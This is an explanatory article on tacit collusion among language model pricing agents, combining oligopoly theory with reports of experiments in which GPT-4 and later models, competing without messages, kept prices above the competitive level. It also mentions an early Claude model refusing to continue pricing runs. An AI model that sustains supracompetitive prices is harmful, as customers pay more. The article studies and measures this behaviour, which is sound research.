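# How group size, observability and horizon affect collusion among language model agents

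## What tacit collusion is and how experiments measure it

Tacit collusion occurs when competing firms keep prices above the competitive level through repeated dealings alone, without any agreement or messages between them. For example, two petrol stations may face each other across a road, where each manager can see the other's prices. Either could win most of the passing trade by charging a few cents less, but both expect the other to match the cut by the afternoon, leaving them to share the same trade at a thinner margin. So neither cuts, and drivers pay more than they would if each manager considered only today's sales. If the managers phoned each other and agreed on a price, the collusion would be explicit and the two stations would form a cartel.

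Economists have studied this behaviour in the laboratory since the 1960s, usually with students playing the firms. Since about 2024 they have also used language models. Prices may depend on how many firms compete, what each can observe about the others, whether they can communicate, and how long they expect to keep competing.

The OECD secretariat's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) distinguishes explicit collusion, which rests on an agreement, from tacit collusion, which requires only that each firm recognise how much its profit depends on what the others do. Experimenters can instead separate the two by whether they let firms exchange messages. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared the same price-setting markets with and without a channel for messages.

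The law treats explicit and tacit collusion very differently. In a 1993 judgment, quoted in the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust 101 tacit collusion*, the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful". The same distinction applies when software sets prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a case in which poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement, which gave American prosecutors an agreement to point to. Sellers generally break no law if their programs reach high prices with no contact between them. Because "collusion" has this legal weight, some researchers avoid the word. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) instead calls prices above the competitive level "supracompetitive".

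### Competition in prices, competition in quantities

Most experiments on oligopolies, which are markets with few sellers, use one of two models. In Bertrand competition, firms set prices and buyers decide how much to buy from each firm. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take the whole output. The competitive benchmark in both models is the static Nash equilibrium, a set of prices or quantities at which no firm could gain by changing only its own choice if the market lasted a single period. The opposite benchmark is the joint-monopoly price, which a single owner of all the firms would choose.

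The Nash benchmark depends considerably on the choice of model. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) reports experiments with human subjects on both models, using the same underlying demand. With two firms and no production costs, the Nash price was 25 under Bertrand competition and 37.50 under Cournot competition, while the joint-monopoly price was 50 in both. A market price of 40 would therefore lie 60 percent of the way from competition to monopoly if the firms set prices, but only 20 percent of the way if they set quantities. If Bertrand firms sell identical products, the Nash price drops to cost because the cheapest seller takes every customer.

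### What a pricing agent receives and returns

A language model pricing agent is a language model that sets one firm's price. Each period, a program sends the model instructions and a history of the market, and the model returns text containing a price. The program then collects all the prices, computes sales and profits, and adds them to the history.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) set the pattern that later studies follow. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave it the firm's unit cost, a price ceiling, and the last 100 periods of every firm's prices and its own sales and profit. Since a language model keeps nothing between calls, each agent also wrote down plans and insights, which the program copied into its next prompt. The researchers did not reveal the demand function, suggest coordination or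 disclose that the rival was a machine. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, shortened the history to 20 periods and limited the notes to 40 words. Bichler and colleagues also tested a different interface, in which the program consults the agent only every 25 periods and the agent returns a probability distribution over prices instead of a single price.

A run is one complete repeated game. Fish and colleagues used runs of 300 periods and Lee used runs of 200, and both measured outcomes over the last 50 periods, when the opening adjustments are mostly over. A run counts as one observation, however many periods it has, because prices within a run are far from independent. Lee compared 50-period stretches of the same run and found that their collusion measures correlated at between 0.75 and 0.99.

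### The logit market and its benchmarks

Most of the agent studies share one market, a Bertrand model with logit demand. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, introduced it to this literature for experiments with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each price earns and increasingly picks the best one. Each of $n$ firms sells one product, and firm $i$ sells

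$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

at price $p_i$, which earns it a profit of $(p_i - c)\,q_i$. The quantity $q_i$ is a share of all potential customers, some of whom buy nothing. The parameter $a$ stands for the quality of the products and $a_0$ for the appeal of buying nothing; $\mu$ measures how different the products are in customers' eyes. As $\mu$ approaches zero the products become perfect substitutes. The standard values are $a=2$, $a_0=0$, $\mu=0.25$ and a unit cost $c$ of 1.

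The Nash price follows from weighing what a firm gains and loses by charging slightly more. It gains on every sale it keeps, in proportion to $q$, and it loses customers at the rate $q(1-q)/\mu$, each worth $p-c$. Setting the two equal gives the condition that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) derives for two firms and that holds for any number of identical ones:

$$p^N = 1 + \frac{\mu}{1-q}.$$

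A single owner of all $n$ products does not care when a customer switches from one of them to another, and loses money only when the customer leaves the market. The relevant share is then that of all the products together:

$$p^M = 1 + \frac{\mu}{1-nq}.$$

The shares depend on the prices, so both equations have to be solved numerically. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) gives the solutions for two and three firms, and Lee gives the solutions for four. The five-firm row below comes from the same equations.

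| Firms | Nash price | Joint-monopoly price | Nash profit per firm | Monopoly profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.223 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 0.120 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 0.081 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 0.062 | 0.169 |

Adding firms widens the gap between the Nash price and the joint-monopoly price. The Nash price falls because each firm has a smaller share of the market, but it never drops below 1.25, however many firms enter, because the products still differ. The joint-monopoly price rises because, in this model, every new firm brings a new product. Customers are then more likely to find something they like, and a single owner could charge them more for it. So changing the number of firms also changes the market itself, apart from any effect on how hard the firms compete.

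### Two indices

Raw prices from markets with different benchmarks are not comparable, and researchers therefore rescale them. The collusion index of Calvano and colleagues does this with profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the Nash profit and $\pi^M$ the joint-monopoly profit. A value of 0 means firms earn what competition would give them, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist would. The price index applies the same formula to prices. Horstmann uses both versions for experiments with people, under the name "degree of tacit collusion", so human and machine results can sit on one scale, provided both start from the same benchmark. That proviso matters. In his comparison of earlier human experiments, Bertrand markets looked more collusive than Cournot markets when he measured from the Nash equilibrium,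 and less collusive when he measured from the price at which firms earn nothing above cost.

Suppose that every firm in the logit market charges 1.60.

| Firms | Price index at 1.60 | Collusion index at 1.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The same price gives a clearly lower collusion index with two firms than with three, but the index barely changes as more firms are added. The differences are larger at lower prices. At a price of 1.40, two firms would be pricing below the competitive level, with an index of −0.28, while five firms would have an index of 0.16. Some studies report the percentage above the Nash price, which has a similar weakness. A price 30 percent above Nash is almost the monopoly price for two firms, but only halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices for five.

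At a price of 1.60, the collusion index exceeds the price index because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price. Above the monopoly price, profit falls again, so the collusion index can be misleading. With four firms, a common price of about 2.71 earns each firm the same profit as the Nash price of 1.33. The collusion index is therefore 0 at both prices, while the price index is 0 at 1.33 and about 1.9 at 2.71. For this reason, Lee reports both indices and puts runs that average more than 0.30 above the monopoly price in a separate category.

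Both indices also remove differences in units. Fish and colleagues multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10, because a language model may treat prices of 1.47 and 14.73 differently. The two-firm Nash price is therefore 1.47, 4.71 or 14.73 in their data, but always 0 on the index.

### Why a high price does not prove collusion

An index measures how far prices or profits are above the competitive level, but not why they are high. Calvano and colleagues follow Joseph Harrington in reserving the word collusion for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. Under such a scheme, firms that keep their prices up can expect rivals to do the same, and a firm that cuts its price can expect retaliation. Without one, firms may charge too much because they have not learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Their example is an early experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning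 programs in a Cournot market produced less than the Nash quantity. The shortfall was even larger when the programs had no memory and were set to maximize only current profit. Such programs cannot punish a rival, so poor learning is the likelier explanation.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call such outcomes spurious collusion and show how to produce them. Two Q-learning programs without memory sold identical products that cost 1 to make and for which customers would pay up to 2. When the programs explored by trying random prices, they nearly always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. When the researchers changed only how the programs explored, by starting them with inflated estimates of what every price would earn, prices ended up far above cost. Forcing a price cut in the middle of a game distinguished spurious collusion from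 real collusion. Patient programs with a memory that had explored at random punished the cut, but programs with spuriously high prices did not.

High prices can arise and disappear without any collusive mechanism. In the model of *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two firms estimate demand from past data by ordinary least squares and maximise only their current profit. Their prices tend towards the competitive level in the long run, but repeatedly rise to collusive levels before the firms cut them again.

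Some researchers use a broader definition. Fish and colleagues apply the term algorithmic collusion to any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also uses it for high prices in general, while acknowledging that collusion in the strict sense is narrower. A good argument for the broader usage is that customers pay the same whatever the mechanism. The narrow definition also doesn't divide cases cleanly into punishment schemes and mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes an equilibrium in which one firm runs a well-behaved learning algorithm and its rival draws prices from a fixed distribution. Neither firm could do better by switching to another algorithm, and prices stay above the competitive level without any threats, so a test for retaliation would find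 none.

If high prices rest on expected retaliation, they should respond to the number of rivals, what firms can observe and how much firms care about the future. If they result from a mistake, they need not respond to any of these, and may disappear with a more capable model. Studies of language model agents therefore try to rule out incompetence. Fish and colleagues chose the model that priced best as a lone seller, and later found that agents in their two-firm markets answered a rival's price cuts with cuts of their own. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) checked beforehand that its agents could find both the monopoly price and the one-period Nash price to within 5 percent. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) argues that general confusion is an unlikely explanation for its results, because its agents chose investments close to the Nash level in the same game in which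 the larger firms held output below the Nash level. These checks help, but an agent may solve a one-period problem, or get its investments right, and still fail to notice over a long run that a different price would earn more.

Lee observed a clear failure of this sort in four of 20 runs with four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. All the firms opened at 3.00 and ended up stuck there, giving a price index of 2.3 and a collusion index of −0.4. In their notes, the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave. But by the demand formula, a firm that cut its price alone to 1.80 would have earned about sixteen times as much in that period. The price was too high even for a cartel, since the four firms' combined profit would have been nearly six times as high if they had all charged 2.05.

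## How the number of firms, monitoring and the future enter the incentive to collude

A firm that undercuts a collusive price earns more today and less afterwards, once its rivals respond. Collusion can last only if the later loss outweighs the immediate gain for every firm. The number of firms, how well they can observe each other and how much they value future profits all affect this comparison.

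### The incentive constraint

The simplest punishment is the grim trigger. Every firm charges the collusive price until somebody charges less, and from then on they all charge the static Nash price for ever. Let $\pi^C$ be a firm's profit per period while collusion lasts, $\pi^D$ its profit in the one period in which it deviates by undercutting the others, and $\pi^N$ its Nash profit. The discount factor $\delta$ is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's, or the probability that the market survives another period. Since a steady profit $\pi$ is worth $\pi/(1-\delta)$ in total, a firm sticks to the collusive price if

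$$\frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

The numerator is the firm's gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus the profit the firm loses in each period of punishment. Every firm has to meet the condition, so one impatient firm is enough to break the scheme.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the condition for $n$ firms with identical products and equal costs. Together the firms earn a collusive profit $\pi$, of which each gets $\pi/n$. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns $\pi$ once, after which a price war reduces every firm's profit to zero. The condition becomes $\delta \ge 1-1/n$. Adding firms makes collusion harder to sustain because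 each firm has more customers to gain by undercutting and a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose.

These thresholds are not hard to meet if $\delta$ reflects only the interest rate. Five firms can then collude as long as the rate is below 25 percent per period, and the rate over a day or a week, which is how often prices change in some markets, is far lower than that. How quickly rivals can respond to a price cut matters more. If firms have to fix their prices for $T$ periods at a time, a firm that undercuts the others keeps its gain for $T$ periods, so $\delta^T$ rather than $\delta$ has to meet the threshold.

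### Thresholds in the logit market

In the agent studies' logit market, products differ, so a price cut wins only some of the rivals' customers. If the rivals stay at the joint-monopoly price, a firm's most profitable cut is to the price that solves $p = 1+\mu/(1-q)$, the same equation that gives the Nash price.

| Firms | Threshold, identical products | Best undercutting price, logit | Profit from undercutting, logit | Threshold, logit |
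|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.66 | 0.412 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.62 | 0.374 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.61 | 0.355 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.59 | 0.343 | 0.62 |

A firm that cheats raises its profit for one period by 22 percent when there are two firms, and doubles it when there are five. The discount factor needed to sustain collusion therefore rises with the number of firms, but it stays far below 0.95, the value that *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* takes from earlier work on Q-learning. At 0.95, even five firms have no reason to leave the monopoly price if they all expect the grim trigger, so this constraint would not explain a failure to collude among five agents.

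The minimum discount factor that sustains collusion depends on the target price and on which price cuts the model allows. The model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* lets a firm choose only between the collusive price and the Nash price. In the logit market, that restriction would lower the thresholds to 0.21 for two firms and 0.43 for five, because a cut to the Nash price is larger than the most profitable cut. Five firms that collude at a price of 1.60 instead of 2.10 need a discount factor of only 0.30, so impatient firms can still collude a little.

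Slow responses could make full collusion unsustainable. At a discount factor of 0.95 per period, two firms facing logit demand can sustain the monopoly price if each price stays in place for up to 18 periods, but five firms can do so only for up to nine. Letting agents set prices only once every 25 periods would therefore rule out full collusion in both cases, if the agents actually discounted at that rate.

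### Secret price cuts

All of this assumes that rivals notice when a firm cheats. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treats detection as the central problem. His firms have agreed on a price and want to keep to it, but each would gain by secretly charging some customers less. Enforcing the agreement therefore means finding out who is cutting prices. If rivals find out slowly or incompletely, the firms have to set prices only a little above the competitive level, where cheating adds little profit.

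Secret discounts to small customers are easy to detect. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one discount, a firm that gives it to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of being found out. Discounts to a few large buyers are harder to spot, and rivals usually have to infer them from the movement of customers. Stigler therefore asked how much business a firm can take before its rivals conclude that chance can't explain their losses. Suppose a market has 100 buyers, and 90 percent of them normally return to their previous seller. With two sellers, a secret price-cutter can gain about 4 percent in sales without arousing suspicion. With ten, it can gain about 5 percent from each rival, or nearly 50 percent in all. If the nine rivals pooled what they knew, the total would fall below 30 percent.

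Stigler used the theory to predict that collusion works best against buyers who disclose the prices they are offered. Governments do this when they open sealed bids in public, which helps colluding bidders catch anyone who breaks the agreement. He also expected the number of rivals to be only one of several influences on collusion. Across 345 American radio stations, he found that advertising rates fell by only about 0.07 percent for each 1 percent increase in the number of stations in a county. He didn't regard his evidence as strong support for the theory.

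A detection probability fits easily into the incentive constraint. Suppose that rivals notice a price cut with probability $\rho$ and then punish it for ever, while an unnoticed cut has no consequences. The condition for sticking to the collusive price is now

$$\frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^D + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\Big[\rho\,\pi^N + (1-\rho)\,\pi^C\Big].$$

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ and collecting terms gives $\delta\rho(\pi^C-\pi^N) \ge (1-\delta)(\pi^D-\pi^C)$, and hence the threshold in the second proposition of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*:

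$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^C+\rho\,(\pi^C-\pi^N)}.$$

When $\rho=1$, this is the earlier condition. As $\rho$ falls towards zero, the threshold rises towards 1, where no firm is patient enough to collude. Each firm's threshold depends on how well its rival can monitor it, so in a market with one well-informed and one poorly informed firm, the well-informed firm has more reason to cheat.

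In the logit market with the best deviation, lowering the detection probability from one to one half raises the threshold discount factor from 0.39 to 0.56 with two firms, and from 0.62 to 0.76 with five. At a detection probability of one in ten, the thresholds are 0.87 with two firms and 0.94 with five. Patient firms can therefore sustain collusion even with very poor monitoring. At $\delta=0.95$, two firms need to detect cheating only 3.4 percent of the time, and five firms 8.5 percent.

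Hiding rivals' prices may not even reduce detection that far. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that detection depends on what firms can infer from the data they have. If demand is steady, a firm can recognise a rival's price cut from the fall in its own sales. In Lee's example, four logit firms charge the monopoly price. If one cuts its price to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's profit drops to 0.08. An agent that saw only its own results could hardly miss this drop, though it wouldn't know which rival had cut its price.

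### Noise and price wars

The formula with $\rho$ leaves out false alarms. A firm may lose customers because a rival cheated or because demand was weak. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this with a game of dice in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. Losing at least 20 happens by chance about one time in twelve. Losing at least 400 rounds out of 1,000 at the same odds practically never happens by chance, but a player who waits for 1,000 rounds gives a cheat plenty of time to keep cheating.

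Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how firms can collude when they can't observe each other's output. Their firms choose quantities and see only the market price, which depends on total output and an unobserved random demand shock. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it falls below that level, a price war begins, and they all produce the Cournot quantity for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A firm that secretly produces more earns more now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these two effects balance, so no firm cheats. Price wars still occur, because low demand can push the price below the trigger level.

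Every firm in this model knows that the others have not cheated, but the price war has to happen anyway. If low prices went unpunished, firms could safely overproduce, and they would stop limiting output in normal times. Green and Porter concluded that economists had been misreading a common pattern in the data. A sharp fall in prices followed by a recovery can be part of a working cartel just as easily as it can be a cartel breaking up and forming again. They thought the American railways of the 1880s were a plausible example. With parameters close to those that Porter estimated for the railways, a price war would start about once a year and last ten weeks.

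Ivaldi and colleagues use a simpler version, which Jean Tirole devised, to show how long the wars must last. Two firms sell identical products and each sees only its own sales. In each period there is a probability $\lambda$ that demand vanishes altogether, so a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether it was unlucky or undercut. Whenever this happens the firms price at cost for $T$ periods. Even a permanent price war deters cheating only if

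$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2(1-\lambda)},$$

which no discount factor satisfies once demand fails more than half the time. Patient firms need far less than a permanent war. With $\delta=0.95$ and demand failing one period in ten, a war of two periods is enough, and it costs the firms about 16 percent of what they would earn if they could observe each other. If demand fails four periods in ten, the war has to last six.

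The firms in the model follow a fairly intricate plan, with a trigger price and a punishment length $T$ that they all know. Green and Porter thought it natural to assume an explicit agreement behind the plan, though a tacit one is logically possible. Firms that can't talk would have to arrive at the same trigger price and $T$ by trial and error.

Noise also makes the number of firms matter more. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on the strength of incentives that depends jointly on patience and the precision of monitoring. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies large groups and measures monitoring by its channel capacity, roughly the most information that the signals can carry about what the players did. Cooperation is impossible if the capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate, which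 is about 5 percent when $\delta=0.95$. A single noisy market price carries a limited amount of information about all the firms together, so the information per firm shrinks as firms enter. This doesn't happen when every firm sees every price exactly, as in most of the agent studies.

### Doubt about what rivals will do

The incentive constraint is the condition under which a firm would collude, given that its rivals are colluding. At the start of a game, no firm knows whether its rivals will collude. A firm that opens with a high price while a rival opens with a low one loses sales, and the constraint does not include the size of that loss.

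To bring it in, suppose that each of two firms chooses between two plans: to follow the grim trigger, or to charge the Nash price throughout. Let $\pi^S$ be the profit of a firm that charges the collusive price while its rival charges the Nash price. If the rival follows the grim trigger, cooperating beats competing by

$$G = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(\pi^C-\pi^N) - (\pi^D-\pi^C),$$

where $\pi^D$ is now the profit from charging the Nash price against a cooperator. If the rival competes, cooperating costs $L=\pi^N-\pi^S$ in the first period and nothing later, since both firms then charge the Nash price. A firm that believes its rival will cooperate with probability $x$ should therefore cooperate if $xG \ge (1-x)L$, which means that $x$ must be at least

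$$x^* = \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

The higher $x^*$ is, the more firms must trust their rivals to start colluding. Economists call doubt about rivals "strategic uncertainty". The value $x^*$ is the size of the "basin of attraction" of always competing, which is the range of beliefs for which competing is the better choice.

Suppose there are $n-1$ rivals and the scheme works only if all of them cooperate. The firm must then believe with probability at least $x^*$ that they all will. If it thinks they decide independently, it must expect each one to cooperate with probability at least $(x^*)^{1/(n-1)}$. The middle column below shows this minimum probability for $x^*=0.3$.

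| Firms | Belief needed about each rival if $x^*=0.3$ | Belief needed in the logit market, $\delta=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The last column applies the same reasoning to the logit market, for firms that choose between the monopoly price with a grim trigger and the Nash price throughout. The calculation accounts for how the opening loss varies with the number of rivals that undercut. In a market of two firms, trying to collude is worthwhile if a firm believes its rival has at least a 5 percent chance of cooperating, but with five firms it must believe the chance is at least 44 percent for each rival. The incentive constraint is slack everywhere in this market, but the confidence in each rival that a firm needs to start colluding rises steeply with the number of firms.

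The rise comes almost entirely from assuming that the four rivals choose independently. If they were certain to choose alike, a belief of about 2 percent would be enough. This matters for markets where every firm runs a copy of the same model.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) tested the measure on students at the University of Pittsburgh. Players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and after each round the game continued with probability 3/4. Everyone earned \$20 if all cooperated and \$11 if all defected. A player who defected while all the others cooperated earned either \$9 or \$1 more than by cooperating, and a player who cooperated when at least one other defected earned less than by defecting, by the same amount. Players learned only whether all the others had cooperated. The researchers chose group sizes and gains from defecting so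 that the needed belief that each other player would cooperate was either 0.33 or 0.69. The table gives cooperation rates in the last five of 20 games.

| Players | Temptation | Belief needed about each other player | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | \$9 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | \$9 | 0.69 | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | \$1 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | \$1 | 0.69 | 36% | 19% |

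The first two rows differ only in the number of players. In both, the incentive constraint requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, and the actual value of 0.75 is well above that. Cooperation nevertheless collapsed when the group grew from two to four. In later rounds, groups of four with a low temptation cooperated about as often as pairs with a high one, as the formula for independent beliefs implies. Boczoń and colleagues also estimated how far players treated the others' choices as correlated, and found very little correlation in the later rounds, 0.03 on a scale from 0 (independence) to 1 (perfect correlation).

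The measure fits first-round choices less well. Players facing the low temptation cooperated far more than it implies. The researchers suggest that some of them did so out of concern for the others, which costs little when the temptation is only \$1. The measure also fails when players have no doubt about what the others will do. In a treatment where players could chat before the game, first-round cooperation rose from under 1 percent to 95 percent.

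There is a related cut-off for two players. If $x^*$ is below one half, a firm with no idea what its rival will do should cooperate. Setting $x^*=1/2$ and solving for the discount factor gives

$$\delta^* = \frac{(\pi^D-\pi^C)+(\pi^N-\pi^S)}{\pi^D-\pi^S},$$

which always exceeds the usual threshold, because it counts the loss from cooperating alone. In the two-firm logit market, with only the monopoly and Nash prices allowed, it is 0.54 instead of 0.21. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a stricter threshold of this kind from a set of axioms and found that it predicted behaviour in the laboratory well. Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, likewise places the point at which people reliably start to cooperate well above the usual threshold.

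### A known last round

The argument for collusion so far assumes that another round might always follow. It fails if the firms know which round is the last. In that round, every firm charges the Nash price because no later round remains in which to punish undercutting. In the round before, the firms know that the next round will be competitive whatever they do, so the threat of competition doesn't deter undercutting and they charge the Nash price again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, holds for any market with a single static Nash equilibrium, however many rounds there are. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls the result the chainstore paradox, because repetition seems like it should matter but doesn't.

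Agent studies usually avoid the problem by not announcing the end. Lee told the agents that the game would last an unknown number of rounds, although every run stopped after 200. The theory's prediction depends on what the players believe about the end. In a long game, even a known end gives firms only a weak motive to undercut. In a logit duopoly that colludes for 300 rounds, undercutting in the last one adds less than a thousandth to a firm's total profit. A firm that didn't reason all the way back from the last round to the first would lose almost nothing by ignoring the end.

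### Many equilibria

When a repeated game has no known end and the players are patient enough, collusion can be an equilibrium, but so can many other outcomes. According to the folk theorem, these include almost any division of profits that leaves each player better off than under punishment. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, extended this result from profits to behaviour, showing that almost anything an observer might see over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is consistent with equilibrium.

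Five logit firms with a discount factor of 0.95 could charge 2.10, 1.60 or the Nash price of 1.31 indefinitely, and in each case no firm would gain by changing its plan alone. The incentive constraint shows which prices firms can sustain but not which one they will reach, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economic theory has little to offer on that second question. They add that, intuitively, larger groups find it harder to settle on a price, especially when the firms differ, but that economists have written little about why.

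## What two language model agents do in a repeated pricing game

Theory does not determine where two patient firms facing logit demand will settle between the Nash price of 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price of 1.92. Fish and colleagues tested where agents running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, would settle in December 2023 and January 2024. Those runs are the starting point for the literature on language model agents, and most later studies borrow their design.

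### The GPT-4 experiment

The researchers chose GPT-4 after testing five models in three runs each as the only seller in the market. GPT-4 was the only model to find the monopoly price, and it did so in all three runs. Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, refused to continue in two of its runs, once objecting that its advice could help to manipulate prices. GPT-4 relied heavily on its written notes. In further runs as the only seller, it found the monopoly price in 12 out of 12, but in only six out of 12 when the program erased its plans and insights after every period.

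In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 periods. Each could see a 100-period market history and its own notes, but they could not send each other messages. The prompt presented the price ceiling as an amount above which no customer would buy. With a unit cost of \$1, the ceiling was \$4.51, more than twice the monopoly price.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, P1 and P2. Both make the user's long-run profit the agent's "TOP PRIORITY" and encourage the agent to "explore many different pricing strategies". P1 adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 instead suggests "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes", mentions that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and tells the agent to settle on a strategy only when confident that no other would earn more.

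Both prompts, with 21 runs each, led to prices and profits above the Nash level. Under P2, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69. Each firm earned 28.6 per 100 potential customers, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. That gives a price index of 0.48 and a collusion index of 0.55. P1 agents charged considerably more, in some runs above the monopoly price, and their combined profits came close to the monopoly level.

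P2 tells agents that lower prices increase sales volume, so P1 agents might have priced higher because they lacked this information. Fish and colleagues checked by asking new agents with no market history about this effect. Agents with either prompt answered correctly 20 times out of 20. The wording must therefore have changed what the agents paid attention to or how they weighed it, rather than what they knew.

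When a P1 agent faced a P2 agent, both charged more than the Nash price, but the P2 agent charged less and earned more. The P1 agent charged less than it did against another P1 agent, so its high prices depended partly on its rival. Prices also stayed above the Nash level when one firm had a better product, when demand fluctuated at random, and when the agents were told in the prompt that earlier profit was preferable to later profit.

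Prompt wording mattered even more in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Competition should leave two bidders who value the item equally with no profit. Agents kept an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value as profit when their prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6 percent when it pointed out that higher bids win more often.

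### Newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, using its "high" reasoning setting and a newer form of memory. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2. They describe both as about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels, but the price index is 0.70 and the collusion index is 0.43.

Two firms that both charged 1.79 in every period would have earned about 32.5 each. The agents earned much less, so they must have charged different prices from each other, changed their prices a lot, or set prices too high in some runs. The median price of 1.72 is below the average price, while the median profit of 29.2 is above the average profit, which suggests that prices were too high in some runs. So a much more capable model still priced well above the Nash level, but not as an efficient cartel would. The replication did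 not include P2, so it did not test whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making, compared seven models in the same two-firm market. In each run, two copies of a model played for 300 periods, and the score was the price index over the last 50. Most models had 21 runs. The researchers counted runs below the Nash price as 0 and runs above the monopoly price as 1. They also tested whether each model could find the best price when it was the only seller.

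| Model | Collusiveness score | Lone-seller runs that found the best price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 3 of 3 |

Each company's newer models scored lower than its older ones, and GPT-5 charged almost exactly the Nash price. However, GPT-5.2's prices do not fit a pattern of better models competing harder, and the two experiments differ in more than the model. GPT-5 ran at a medium reasoning setting, with different instructions, and had to request market data through software tools. *EconEvals* describes its collusion results as preliminary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is particularly hard to interpret, because a model that cannot find the best price on its own may charge too much by mistake. Counting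 prices below the Nash level as 0 also raises the scores, so a model that priced above that level in half its runs and equally far below it in the other half would still get a positive score.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the original experiment with both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. P1 again produced clearly higher prices than P2, but prices with both prompts were lower than with GPT-4. Of the 21 runs with P1, 16 ended above the Nash price and one above the monopoly price. The average price with P2 was below the Nash price. The prompt wording therefore also affected prices with another company's model, but the original finding that both prompts lead to high prices did not replicate. In a comparison with seven runs per condition, a warning that the market was being monitored reduced the price index under P1 from 0.57 to 0.24.

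In all these markets, the competing products differ from one another. Bichler and colleagues found that two language model agents could keep prices above cost even with identical products, but only when the agents were deployed in certain ways.

### Fear of price wars

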